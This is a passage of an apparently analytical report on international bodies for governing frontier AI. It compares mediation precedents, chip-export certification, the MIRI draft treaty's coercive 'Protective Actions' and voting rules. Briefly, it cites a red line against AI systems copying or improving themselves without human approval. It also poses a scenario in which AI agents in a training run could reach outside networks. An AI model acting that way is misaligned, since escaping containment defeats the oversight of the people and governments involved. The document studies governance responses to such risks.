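
A change of government in Argentina led to the breakthrough with Chile. Argentina lost the Falklands War in 1982, and Raúl Alfonsín, the elected president who took office in December 1983, wanted a settlement. More than 80% of Argentine voters supported the draft treaty in a non-binding referendum, and the two countries signed it in November 1984. Argentina's Senate approved it by a single vote.

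Chile kept the islands, as it had under the award. The arbitrators could rule only on an area the two governments had marked out, while the Pope could include the ocean beyond it and so give Argentina something in return. That flexibility is the best argument for offering mediation after a binding decision has failed. But the mediation, which continued after Samoré died, succeeded partly because the Pope could wait almost six years for a more willing government.

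### Timor-Leste and Australia

Timor-Leste and Australia went through the first compulsory conciliation under the Law of the Sea Convention. Australia had opted out of binding decisions on its sea boundaries in 2002, two months before Timor-Leste became independent. The convention allows this, but a state that opts out may have to attend conciliation instead. Timor-Leste started the procedure in April 2016.

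Relations between Timor-Leste and Australia were poor, and Timor-Leste accused Australia of bugging its government offices during treaty talks in 2004. Australia argued that the case could not go ahead because both countries had agreed in a 2006 treaty not to pursue their boundary claims for fifty years. The five conciliators rejected that objection in September 2016, and Australia stayed in the process.

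The commission then worked much as a mediator would, mostly in private and often with each side separately, and either government could reject its proposals. It arranged some early concessions: Timor-Leste ended the 2006 treaty without opposition from Australia, and dropped two arbitration cases against Australia. The governments agreed on the main terms in August 2017 and signed a boundary treaty on 6 March 2018, nearly two years after the case began.

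Australia had its own reasons to cooperate. It was urging China to respect a 2016 ruling under the same convention, so ignoring a commission created by that convention would have been awkward. Compulsory attendance probably works best for governments that care about such inconsistencies.

The conciliators were less successful with the companies. They met the consortium that held the rights to Greater Sunrise, a large gas field, and tried to get agreement on whether to pipe the gas to Timor-Leste or Australia. The treaty left this open, giving Timor-Leste 70% of the governments' revenue if the gas goes there and 80% if it goes to Australia. The field was still undeveloped in 2025. Similarly, two governments might agree on who may review a training run without settling what the developer will do next.

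### The Standing Consultative Commission

The United States and the Soviet Union created the Standing Consultative Commission in 1972 to deal with questions about their first nuclear arms control agreements. Either country could raise a complaint, but there was no mediator, and both had to agree to any solution. Delegations met in Geneva at least twice a year, and neither country could make the proceedings public without the other's consent.

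In the 1970s this worked fairly well for minor problems. The Soviet Union complained that shelters over American missile silos blocked its satellites' view, and the United States later made them smaller. The Americans complained that the Soviets seemed to be testing an air defence radar against missiles, which the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty prohibited. The tests stopped soon afterwards. Both governments could correct their behaviour quietly, without giving up much or admitting that they had broken a treaty.

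The Krasnoyarsk radar was a harder case. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only at the edge of a country's territory and facing outwards, because a radar further inland could help guide a missile defence. Soviet representatives told the commission it was for tracking objects in space.

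The commission could not resolve the disagreement. The Reagan administration made its accusation public in January 1984, which reduced the value of private talks. The Soviet Union let members of the US Congress visit the radar site in 1987 and then suspended construction. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze did not admit that the radar violated the treaty until October 1989. By then Mikhail Gorbachev's government wanted further arms agreements, which the United States had refused to conclude while the radar stood.

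Like the commission, the US–China incident channel has no third party, and it could probably clear up a misunderstanding about an AI agent in the same way. The radar dispute is a better guide to what would happen if one side had invested heavily in a project the other considered dangerous. An AI project would be harder to verify, because the Americans could photograph the radar during its years of construction, but photographs would not show China the purpose of a training run in Texas.

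### Complaints against companies

About fifty governments adhere to the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies, and each has an office called a National Contact Point. Trade unions, campaign groups and others can ask this office to help with a complaint against a company. If the office decides that the complaint merits further examination, it offers mediation or similar help, which the company is free to decline. Since a revision in 2023, the guidelines' advice on preventing harm has also covered the development and use of technology, so a complaint about an AI developer would fall within their scope.

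Contact points received more than 500 complaints in their first twenty years. According to the OECD, about half of those they accepted between 2011 and 2015 ended in an agreement. That is a good result for a voluntary procedure, but contact points choose which complaints to accept, and an agreement may change little. OECD Watch, a network of campaign groups, examined 250 complaints in 2015 and found that only 14% had led to some beneficial result and about 1% had directly improved conditions for the people affected.

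One successful mediation ended in something close to a pause. In October 2013 the conservation group WWF complained to the British contact point about SOCO International, an oil company exploring in Virunga National Park in the Democratic Republic of Congo. After mediation, SOCO promised in June 2014 not to drill there unless UNESCO and the Congolese government agreed that drilling was compatible with the park's World Heritage status. Mediation gave SOCO a way to stop, but it was probably not the main reason the company did so, since SOCO was under heavy public pressure by then.

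If a company declines mediation, the contact point can publish a statement and make recommendations. The British office did this with the mining company Vedanta, concluding in 2009 that it had failed to consult an indigenous community in India properly. In 2015, after China Gold International Resources did not respond to an offer of mediation over a mine in Tibet, the Canadian government also withdrew its trade support for the company abroad. A company that needs no such support risks little more than bad publicity by refusing.

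### Unofficial meetings between American and Chinese experts

An outside mediator has already brought American and Chinese AI specialists together. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that the Shaikh Group, known for mediation in the Middle East, had convened two meetings in Geneva the previous year. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere met experts from Tsinghua University and other Chinese institutions. The American, British and Chinese governments knew about the talks.

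Scientists meet separately in the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In Beijing in March 2024, participants including Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao agreed on several red lines. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have also held talks on AI and national security since 2019, without an outside convenor, and have published a shared glossary.

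These meetings show that a convenor can bring together developers and experts from both countries, who can agree on definitions and even on dangers. It is unclear whether the meetings influenced the governments. Officials from the two countries held their first formal talks on AI in May 2024, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, but both governments had other reasons to talk. People who attend such meetings already favour cooperation, and none of the participants could promise to delay a training run on their government's behalf.

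### How AI training compares

The table sets the earlier 87-day training run beside one dispute from each of the four cases.

| Dispute | Parties | Time to a result | What outsiders could see | Could the parties reverse course? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beagle Channel | Two states | Almost six years | Islands and troop movements | Yes, troops could withdraw |
| Timor Sea | Two states, with companies consulted | 23 months | Location of the gas field | Yes, the gas was still in the ground |
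| Krasnoyarsk radar | Two states | About six years | The building, but not its purpose | Yes, by dismantling it |
| Virunga | A company and a campaign group | Eight months | The exploration area | Yes, before drilling |
| Training run | Two states and a developer, perhaps also states that supply chips or host data centres | Useful only within weeks | Little without access | Easily before the run, perhaps not after someone copies the model |

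Speed is the most obvious difference. Even the Virunga case took more than twice as long as the whole training run, which is another reason to choose mediators in advance. An AI body could also mediate disputes over rules for future runs, where a delay of several months matters less.

Privacy helped the conciliators in the Timor Sea dispute, and it helped the two superpowers deal with minor complaints. But in all four cases the parties could locate what they were arguing about. With AI, the objecting state may not know that a training run exists, so inspectors would have to provide the kind of facts that came from satellites and maps in the other cases.

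The number of parties need not be a major obstacle to mediation, because the United States and China have most of the large-scale computing power and an agreement between them would cover most frontier training. Involving developers makes an agreement harder to carry out, as Greater Sunrise shows, but each government has legal means to influence companies on its territory. Mediation would look much less promising if a dozen countries had comparable developers.

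Pausing a training run is easier to reverse than going ahead with it, which partly helps a mediator. A developer can delay a run, or save its progress and stop halfway, so a short pause costs money but leaves most options open. Once a run has gone ahead, nobody can reliably recover a stolen model or make researchers forget what they learned from it. This makes a standstill as valuable as the Montevideo agreement was for Chile and Argentina, but also harder to get if one side believes that a few months' lead will be permanent.

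Several conditions recur in the more successful cases. Argentina and Chile both wanted to avoid a war, and the mediator could extend the negotiations to the ocean. Australia had a legal duty to attend and a reputation to protect. SOCO faced public pressure, and the Soviet Union wanted agreements that the radar was holding up. In the Soviet case, as in the Beagle Channel dispute, a new leadership was also more willing to settle than the old one.

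AI governance has some of these conditions. The United States and China both say they want to avoid serious accidents, and they have trade and technology to bargain over, although concessions on chip restrictions would be far more contentious than concessions on fishing waters. They have no duty to attend mediation over AI, no agreed facts about each other's training runs and no third party with much influence over both. Drafters could create the duty and help establish agreed facts, but they could not supply an influential third party or the years that Argentina and Chile had to wait for one.

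## What the body could do when a party refuses

A government can decline mediation, turn inspectors away or ignore a finding. The body then has to accept the refusal or find a way to penalise it. It would usually need its members to impose any penalty, because an international organisation cannot restrict trade or use force on its own.

### Five levels of pressure

| Consequence | Who acts | On what authority | Does the refusing party still have a real choice? |
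|---|---|---|---|
| Private notice | The body's staff | The founding text | Yes, it can explain, correct the problem or do nothing |
| Published finding | The body | The founding text | Yes, at some cost to its reputation |
| Loss of benefits | The members, by vote | Rules that the party accepted when it joined | Usually, since it keeps what it had before joining |
| Exclusion from markets or chips | Member states, through customs and export laws | National law, perhaps with a treaty duty to use it | Only if somebody else will trade with it |
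| Prohibition backed by force | One state or a coalition | The Security Council, or a disputed claim of self-defence | No, unless it can defend itself |

A private notice lets a government correct a mistake without embarrassment. The Soviet Union and the United States settled minor complaints this way in Geneva. A notice about AI needs a short deadline. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a state ten days to answer a request for clarification, which is more than a tenth of the 87-day training run in the earlier example. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues allows 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to explain.

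If the party's explanation for refusing is poor, the body can publish its finding. Publication will worry a company that sells to banks and hospitals more than it will worry a defence ministry that trains models for its own use.

The record of withdrawing benefits is discouraging. In March 2007 the IAEA's board suspended 22 technical aid projects in Iran, but Iran went on enriching uranium. In April 2021 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended Syria's voting rights after inspectors concluded that its air force had used chemical weapons. Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024 without having fully accounted for its stocks. Both governments valued their programmes more than the benefits they lost. An AI body could offer more, such as computing power or help with testing, but the United States and China would need it least.

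### Certifying states instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions and rely on access to markets. Under this plan, a state first writes agreed minimum standards for AI into its law. The organisation then examines the law and the national regulator's ability to enforce it, and certifies the state if both are good enough.

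They sketched one possible standard, under which a state would require three kinds of licence:

- for developing and releasing models trained with more than, for example, 10^24 FLOP;
- for companies that use more than a set amount of computing power for training;
- for data centres with more than, for example, 1,000 advanced chips, which could not rent them to unlicensed developers.

The organisation would assess states rather than developers, mainly to protect secrets, since national rather than foreign officials would examine the developers. A small country without a capable regulator could ask the organisation to monitor its companies, but the country would still have to impose any penalties itself.

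Members would put pressure on uncertified states through trade. They would refuse products whose supply chain includes AI from those states, and could stop selling them specialised chips. For example, a Korean carmaker that designed its brakes with a model trained in an uncertified country could no longer sell those cars in certified markets, so it would probably switch to another model. The developer would then lose a Korean customer even though the Korean government had no dispute with it. But a customs officer can't tell from a brake which model designed it, so the rule would depend on companies' records of their suppliers. Trager and colleagues acknowledged that software is harder to control than physical goods.

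They also suggested making these trade restrictions a condition of certification. Sanctions often fail because each country hopes that others will bear the cost of imposing them. Under this rule, a state that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk losing its own certificate. But the arrangement could break down quickly, because if a state with a very large market left, the others would have to cut trade with it or give up the rule.

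To support this design, Trager and colleagues cited a 2022 review of research on treaties by Steven Hoffman and others. The review found that most kinds of treaty had failed to produce their intended effects, except those governing trade and finance. An AI treaty that uses trade as a penalty is still a treaty about safety, so this result supports the design only indirectly. Stronger support comes from the review's finding that enforcement was the only design choice with the potential to make other kinds of treaty more effective.

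The United States would not currently meet the proposed standard, because Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing. Members would have to either restrict trade with the country that develops most of the leading models or weaken the standard until the United States met it. The proposal also leaves out military AI.

### What aviation audits and financial lists have achieved

ICAO audits how well each state oversees its own airlines, airports and aircraft. It can flag a serious gap as a "significant safety concern", but other governments decide how to respond. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) independently assesses whether a country meets ICAO standards, and can restrict that country's airlines if it doesn't.

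This pressure has often worked, though at very different speeds. South Korea lost the FAA's top rating in August 2001 and regained it that December. Thailand had more to repair and took longer. After ICAO issued a warning about its oversight in 2015, Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai airlines, and the FAA lowered its rating. ICAO removed the warning in 2017, but the FAA did not restore the top rating until 2025. Countries can also get help. According to Trager and colleagues, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained staff in Kyrgyzstan after an ICAO audit in 2016, and the country resolved the safety concern.

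Russia shows the limits of the method. In 2022, after invading Ukraine, it put hundreds of foreign-owned airliners on its register so its airlines could keep them despite sanctions. ICAO flagged Russia's safety oversight, and the FAA lowered the country's rating. Russian airlines had already lost most of their Western routes, so the warnings had little further effect, and the airlines continued to fly at home and to friendly countries.

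The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries created in 1989 to combat money laundering, also assesses states. It examines their laws and, separately, whether the laws work. Countries that have agreed to correct serious weaknesses go on its "grey" list, and the worst cases go on a "black" list. No treaty makes the FATF's recommendations binding, but listed countries face pressure from governments and from banks, which apply extra checks to business with those countries or stop doing it.

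The lists appear to have substantial economic effects. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduces the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki found a smaller effect in bank transfer data, with listed countries receiving up to 10% fewer payments from abroad. Countries are listed because of problems that may also deter investors, so neither study can fully separate the effect of listing from the effect of those problems.

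Governments respond to the lists too. The political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries were quicker to adopt the FATF's rules against terrorist financing, especially if their banks depended on foreign ones. It is less clear how much money laundering this prevents. The FATF reported in 2022 that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36% in 2012, but that many still had trouble making them work. Similarly, a certified AI regulator could have an excellent statute but too few engineers to apply it.

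Both systems work best against countries that need foreign markets more than those markets need them. North Korea has faced the FATF's most severe measures for more than a decade without giving way. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but did not blacklist it, despite several requests from Ukraine. For AI, the states whose cooperation matters most are also the least exposed to this kind of pressure, since a country that refused American models, for example, would often hurt its own companies first.

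### Belfield's agency and the Secure Chips Agreement

Chips may provide more leverage than finished products. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed an International AI Agency and a Secure Chips Agreement that would support each other.

The agency would have a dual mandate modelled on the IAEA's. It would spread the benefits of frontier AI, for example by helping countries acquire skills and computing power. The promise of these benefits gives countries without frontier developers a reason to join. The agency would also try to ensure that developers build and release models safely. Unlike the organisation that Trager and colleagues proposed, it would monitor companies and data centres directly, although Belfield regarded this as a difference of degree. He expected it to grow out of existing work in stages. National institutes would first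 test models and agree on methods, and international audits of data centres would come last.

Under the Secure Chips Agreement, members would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that the agency had found compliant. Similarly, parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty may supply nuclear material to states without nuclear weapons only under IAEA safeguards. A refusing state could keep the chips it already owned, but new generations of chips soon make old ones uncompetitive, so its developers would fall behind. If the state later complied, members could resume exports.

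The restriction would affect little other trade. Belfield cited an estimate that these chips make up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. A registry could begin with reports from only six companies, including Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Later, governments could require chips that stop working unless they regularly receive an electronic permit, which would make smuggled chips far less useful. The states issuing the permits could also use them to switch off a customer's data centre, so importing governments would want a say in when those states could do so.

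Belfield described three drawbacks and answered each of them.

- A ban encourages smuggling and domestic chip production. He replied that existing American controls already do this, that smuggling had been small, and that self-sufficiency was years if not decades away.
- The agreement could divide the world into those who may have the technology and those who may not, as critics say of the nuclear treaty. He accepted that large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent it if they had no effective regulation of their own.
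- China might see it as hostile. He argued that it would be an improvement for China, because the controls then in force had no route back to advanced chips through compliance.

The reply about smuggling is the weakest. Scher and colleagues thought smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and one million H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2023, into China. They calculated that 100,000 of these chips working together could complete the earlier run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP in about ten days. Smuggled chips are unlikely to be in one place, but even the lower estimate is too high to dismiss.

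Belfield thought an agency of American allies without China was more likely than one that included it. Such an agency could set good standards for its members, but it would have no access to China's frontier developers, the second-largest group.

### The agreement to prevent superintelligence

The most far-reaching mandate comes from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI. In a draft first published in November 2025, they proposed stopping the development of superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until someone can build it safely, which they thought might take decades. People could keep using existing models.

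The draft sets limits by the size of a training run:

- Below 10^22 FLOP, developers need no permission.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, they must report the run in advance, use only approved techniques and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is prohibited, with possible exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.
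- Further training of an existing model is prohibited above 10^23 FLOP.

The run in the earlier example is ninety times the general limit. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, took about three times the limit. The article requires approval for runs in the middle range, but the commentary describes only a duty to report them. Drafters would have to resolve this inconsistency, because the power to stop a run is much greater than the right to be told about it.

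Enforcement would rely mainly on controlling chips. Within 120 days, each state would have to bring every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into declared and monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and could perform 10^22 FLOP in a week, but would need two years to perform 10^24. Owners could keep their chips and use them for permitted work. States would need approval to move chips, and would normally refuse to sell any to countries outside the agreement.

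The researchers would also ban or monitor research into better training methods, more efficient AI chips and new approaches to AI. They regretted this but considered it necessary because efficiency gains would undermine the limits. If efficiency tripled each year, an ability that takes 10^24 FLOP today could be developed without permission in a little over four years. To check compliance, officials could interview scientists who had worked in restricted fields and track where they were employed. Few governments have imposed such controls on civilian scientists in peacetime, and universities would probably resist them even if they accepted the limits on chips.

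Scher and colleagues would put an Executive Council in charge, with the United States and China as its initial members. If a state's explanation does not settle a complaint, the council may order an inspection, and the state must admit the inspectors within 24 hours. If the council finds a violation, it may impose more monitoring, require the state to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend the draft's "Protective Actions". These include sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres.

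Any party could also take a Protective Action on its own if it had credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence. The target could be a state that never joined. The draft requires the action to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. The attacker must publish its reasons, try to spare civilians and stop when the threat ends, and it may not seek territory or a change of government. The other parties promise not to retaliate, and the council reviews the action afterwards.

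The council acts only by consensus, which weakens these safeguards. It could not find the United States or China in violation without that country's agreement. If one of them cheated, the other could respond only with its own sanctions or a unilateral Protective Action. The council also could not condemn an unjustified attack by either country, because the attacker would have a veto. The draft justifies early strikes as self-defence, but that claim is doubtful because the Charter requires an armed attack. A state outside the agreement would not have consented to any of this.

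Under the MIRI draft, leaving would be almost as hard as refusing. A state could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but during that year it would have to remove or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. Afterwards it would still be a possible target. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice and does not require departing states to disarm. A government that signed the MIRI draft therefore could not, in practice, take back its consent.

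The researchers did not expect governments to accept all this at once, and proposed six stages:

1. The United States and China declare that they will not be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and start tracking chips.
2. They open secure channels, exchange confidential reports each year and announce large training runs in advance.
3. They negotiate limits and test ways to verify them.
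4. The agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers work on making superintelligence safe.
6. The world builds it with safeguards.

The incident channel that the United States and China are establishing resembles part of the second stage, but the two governments have not made the declaration on cyberattacks. The early stages are useful even to governments that would never accept the fourth stage.

A related draft treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a broader governing structure. All parties would meet in a conference with one vote each. A 15-member council would consist of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states, and could approve an inspection by simple majority. Neither the United States nor China could therefore single-handedly block an inspection of its own data centres. That makes the agency more credible to other countries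 but gives both powers a reason not to join.

### The case that consent is too weak

The argument for coercion starts from the possibility that a single uncontrolled system could kill everyone. Suppose ten states could each build one, and each has a 95% chance of keeping its promises in any given year. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten do so is

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60 in one year

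0.95^50 ≈ 0.08 over five years

Even if each member were very reliable, a voluntary regime would still probably fail within a few years. Scher and colleagues estimated that an American pause would gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint pause by the United States and China might gain a couple of years before a developer elsewhere caught up. They also rejected voluntary registration of chips, because some owners would refuse and each government would assume that the other was hiding chips.

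In the magazine Persuasion in June 2026, Andrea Miotti, who heads the advocacy group ControlAI, similarly called for an international prohibition on superintelligence. He proposed export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation against outsiders who tried to build it, but not military strikes. He thought this feasible because a few companies in friendly countries control the supply of advanced chips, but warned that better algorithms and smaller chips could end that advantage within a few years.

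A defender of consent can reply that the number of states matters a lot. With only two, the chance that both keep their promises for five years is 0.95^10, or 60%, compared with 8% for ten states. Few countries can train a frontier model without chips from abroad, so an agreement among the United States, China and the main chip-producing countries would leave few others able to train one on their own. Inspections and shared benefits could also make states more reliable. If they raised each state's yearly chance of keeping its promise to 99.5%, ten states would have a 78% chance of lasting five years. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that making a few promises more reliable can help as much as punishing states that refuse to make any.

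Supporters of coercion would be right that 78% is far too low if failure means extinction, but many experts and governments don't accept that premise. A government that considers the danger remote will see the threat of sanctions as a larger risk than the AI system the sanctions are meant to prevent.

### The case against coercive powers

Giving the body coercive powers may keep out the countries it needs most. The United States has rejected centralised international control of AI, and China objects to unilateral economic pressure. Either country could refuse to join a body with authority to punish it, and nobody could force it to join. Both have nuclear weapons, so a threat to bomb a data centre in Texas or Guizhou would hardly be credible.

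Scher and colleagues reply that these two governments would lead the coalition and would accept strict rules once they understood the danger. They acknowledge that neither government was concerned enough in mid-2025. But if they are right, even the strongest mandate would depend on consent, at least from Washington and Beijing, and its coercive powers would work mainly against everyone else.

One objection is that such powers protect the countries already ahead. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would both have to approve medium-sized training runs in every member state and sales of chipmaking equipment between members. A country like India would need permission from its two largest competitors to develop its own industry. Scher and colleagues answer that members would gain security and access to AI for permitted uses, and that the limits on training would bind the leaders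 too. The second point is a good one, because the nuclear treaty, by contrast, let five countries keep their weapons. But a freeze would still leave American and Chinese companies with the best existing models and most of the chips.

Using force also risks war. The MIRI researchers cited several precedents for military action against weapons programmes, but the consequences were mixed. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that the attack led Saddam Hussein to start a secret and more determined weapons programme. After American and British air strikes in December 1998, UN inspectors did not return to Iraq for almost four years. When Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, whose inspectors could no longer verify the location of about 440 kilograms of highly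 enriched uranium.

The exchange would be worse with AI. A strike can destroy chips, but somebody may already have copied the model to another country. The attacker would also have to judge from outside whether a data centre was training a forbidden model or serving customers. Scher and colleagues reply that governments will use force anyway if they feel threatened enough, so writing down the conditions for force may limit its use and deter cheating. That could help, but a country is unlikely to keep a promise not to retaliate after an attack on its own territory.

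### Is losing market access an inducement or coercion?

Trade restrictions lie between persuasion and force, and the legal test for coercion does not clearly settle whether a joint refusal to sell chips is coercive. The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested in 1969 that an offer makes someone better off than they would be in the normal course of events, while a threat makes them worse off. On this view, the Secure Chips Agreement would be an offer to China, which American controls already cut off from the best chips, but a threat to the United Arab Emirates, which buys them now. The answer also depends on what counts as normal, and China would say that free trade in chips was normal until the United States disrupted it.

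A trade dispute from the 1990s is a close parallel. The United States barred shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets, and India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the World Trade Organization. In 1998 its Appellate Body accepted that a country may sometimes make market access depend on another country's policies. It still ruled against the United States, because the United States had in effect demanded that other countries copy its programme and had negotiated seriously with only some of them. The United States then agreed to certify comparably effective programmes, and in 2001 the Appellate Body rejected Malaysia's challenge to the revised rules.

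The ruling suggests how members could keep certification closer to an inducement. They could require a safety result but let each state choose how to achieve it, negotiate with every affected country, and restrict only products connected to the danger. The last condition will become harder to meet. If AI helps design most goods, a ban on everything made with uncertified AI would be close to a general embargo. Members could avoid this by limiting the ban to AI services and to products in which a faulty model could injure someone.

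A chip restriction is harder to describe as an inducement, because the refusing state may have no other supplier. Even if the restriction is lawful, members should not claim that it leaves that state a free choice.

The restriction would be easier to defend if the refusing state could end it by its own actions. The Financial Action Task Force gives each country on its grey list an action plan with deadlines, and sends assessors to confirm the work before it removes the country. An AI body could handle chip restrictions the same way, and let the state ask independent experts to review the finding against it.

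## Who would belong to the body, vote in it and host it

After the body's experts draft a finding, its members must decide whether to adopt it. The voting rule affects the mandate as much as the list of powers does. If the state under review has a veto, even strong powers are of little use against that state.

### One finding under three voting rules

Suppose the body has 35 members, including the United States and China, and an American company is preparing the earlier run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP. The experts conclude that AI agents in the run could reach outside networks. In a draft finding, they call the containment inadequate and recommend a thirty-day delay. The members vote 22 in favour and one against, with 12 abstentions, the same split as in September 2005, when the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors found that Iran had breached its safeguards agreement. In this case the United States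 casts the only vote against, and China votes in favour.

Under consensus, a decision passes only if nobody formally objects, so the American objection is enough to stop the finding. The United States might accept a milder text that welcomes the company's efforts, but this would not tell other governments whether they were in danger. Consensus also becomes harder as a body grows. If each of the 35 members had only a 2% chance of objecting, independently of the others, the chance that nobody objected would be

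0.98^35 ≈ 0.49

so about half of all findings would fail.

Some organisations have softened the rule. The OECD's working group on bribery adopts its reports by "consensus minus one", so the country under review cannot block them alone. The American finding would pass under this rule unless at least one ally also objected. In the World Trade Organization, dispute rulings stand unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject them. But appointing judges to the organisation's Appellate Body still required ordinary consensus. The United States blocked the appointments, and by December 2019 too few judges were left to hear appeals. An AI body would therefore have to protect its appointments and budget, as well as its findings, from a veto.

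The finding also fails in a council of two powers, like the one in the MIRI draft, because the United States votes against it. But if the American company had rented a data centre in the United Arab Emirates, the United States and China could adopt a finding against the Emirates, which would have no vote. The two powers could also protect each other, for example by quietly agreeing to drop one case each.

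Under majority rule, the adverse finding passes by 22 votes to 1, with the United States opposed. The founding text would have to specify how to count abstentions, because 22 is only 63% of the 35 members and would fall short if the rule required two-thirds of the whole membership. The United States could ignore a recommendation, and it might also reduce its cooperation, which matters because inspectors need the host state to let them in. After the IAEA's board voted in February 2006 to report Iran to the Security Council, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which had given inspectors wider access.

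The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, lets its parties tighten limits on chemicals it already covers by a two-thirds vote if they cannot reach consensus. The two-thirds must include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. An AI body could similarly count states with frontier developers separately from states without them, so that no single country could block a finding and the many states without developers could not outvote the few that have them. If five members had such developers, for example, a finding could pass with the support of three of them, even if the United States voted against it and the fifth abstained.

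### OpenAI's American-led body

In May 2026 OpenAI supported the idea of a US-led international AI body that would include China. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the body would likely set safety benchmarks, share information about risks and coordinate policy on high-risk uses of AI. The article does not mention a trigger for reviews, a right of access or a voting rule. The body as described is closer to a forum than an inspectorate, although its members could add powers later.

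The United States could "lead" the body by just providing the chair and the headquarters, or by having more votes than any other member, as it does at the International Monetary Fund. The Fund's most important decisions need 85% of the votes, so the United States, with about 16%, can block them alone.

An AI body could weight votes by computing power. On the UN panel's figures for the largest AI supercomputers, the United States would have about 75% of the votes, China 15% and everyone else 10%. The threshold for a decision would then determine who ran the body:

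- At a simple majority, the United States decides alone.
- At 80%, nobody can act without the United States, but the United States and the smaller states together have 85% and can overrule China.
- At 86%, both the United States and China must agree, so the body works like a council of two.

China would have little reason to accept either of the lower thresholds. The weighting would also encourage the race the body is supposed to calm, since a country could gain votes by building more data centres.

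Still, a body that included both countries would cover most frontier training, which no existing multilateral arrangement does. Its weakness is political, because Beijing has spent more than a year building its own organisation.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Twenty-nine states signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). It will be an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai, not a UN agency, although the UN Secretary-General attended the signing.

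Ten of the founding members are African and twelve are Asian, and the others include Brazil, Cuba, Russia and Serbia, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The Business Times' opinion piece *Waico* notes that no G7 or EU country was among the original signatories. Eight more states, including Vietnam, Iran, Tanzania and Georgia, signed at the end of July, according to Qianlong's *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). By 9 November the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026).

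A treaty of this kind usually doesn't bind a state that has signed it until the state also ratifies or accepts it. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026), and the foreign ministry said China was the first country to do so. Russia published its acceptance on 18 November, according to Sputnik's *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定* (2026).

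It is less certain that the treaty is in force. *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, on the Russian business site Klerk, gives 26 November as the date the agreement takes effect, but it gives the same date for the Russian government's decree. Russian decrees often take effect about a week after publication, so the date may apply only to the decree. On 9 November the Chinese foreign ministry was still speaking of preparations to get the organisation running. As of early December, it is safest to say that 38 states have signed the agreement, at least China and Russia have formally accepted it, and WAICO's legal existence is unconfirmed.

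WAICO's announced work is mostly about access to AI. According to Клерк.ру, WAICO will help countries exchange technology, align their national strategies, run joint research and education projects, and introduce AI in industry and medicine. The Chinese foreign ministry emphasised training and practical help for the Global South, and none of this work requires examining a training run.

WAICO could still become influential. The Business Times column argues that WAICO can shape how countries use AI without any formal authority. If ministries in dozens of countries learn to use and test AI through its programmes, they may also adopt its technical standards. But members would probably need a new agreement before WAICO could review frontier AI, and the United States would be unlikely to send evidence about its developers to Shanghai.

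### The United Nations, the G7 and the G20

States could create a UN body in two ways. The General Assembly could establish it by resolution, as it did the scientific panel. This is relatively quick but gives the body no authority over states. Governments could instead negotiate a separate treaty and connect the new organisation to the UN, as they did with ICAO. The treaty could give the organisation a right to inspect, but only in countries that ratified it.

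The UN has had more success in building norms for AI than in regulating it. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI and a Chinese one on helping countries develop their capabilities, both without a vote. Neither resolution created obligations, which made both easier to accept. Norms can later become law. The Assembly's 1963 declaration of principles on outer space led to the Outer Space Treaty in 1967, but the UN's cyberspace norms have stayed voluntary.

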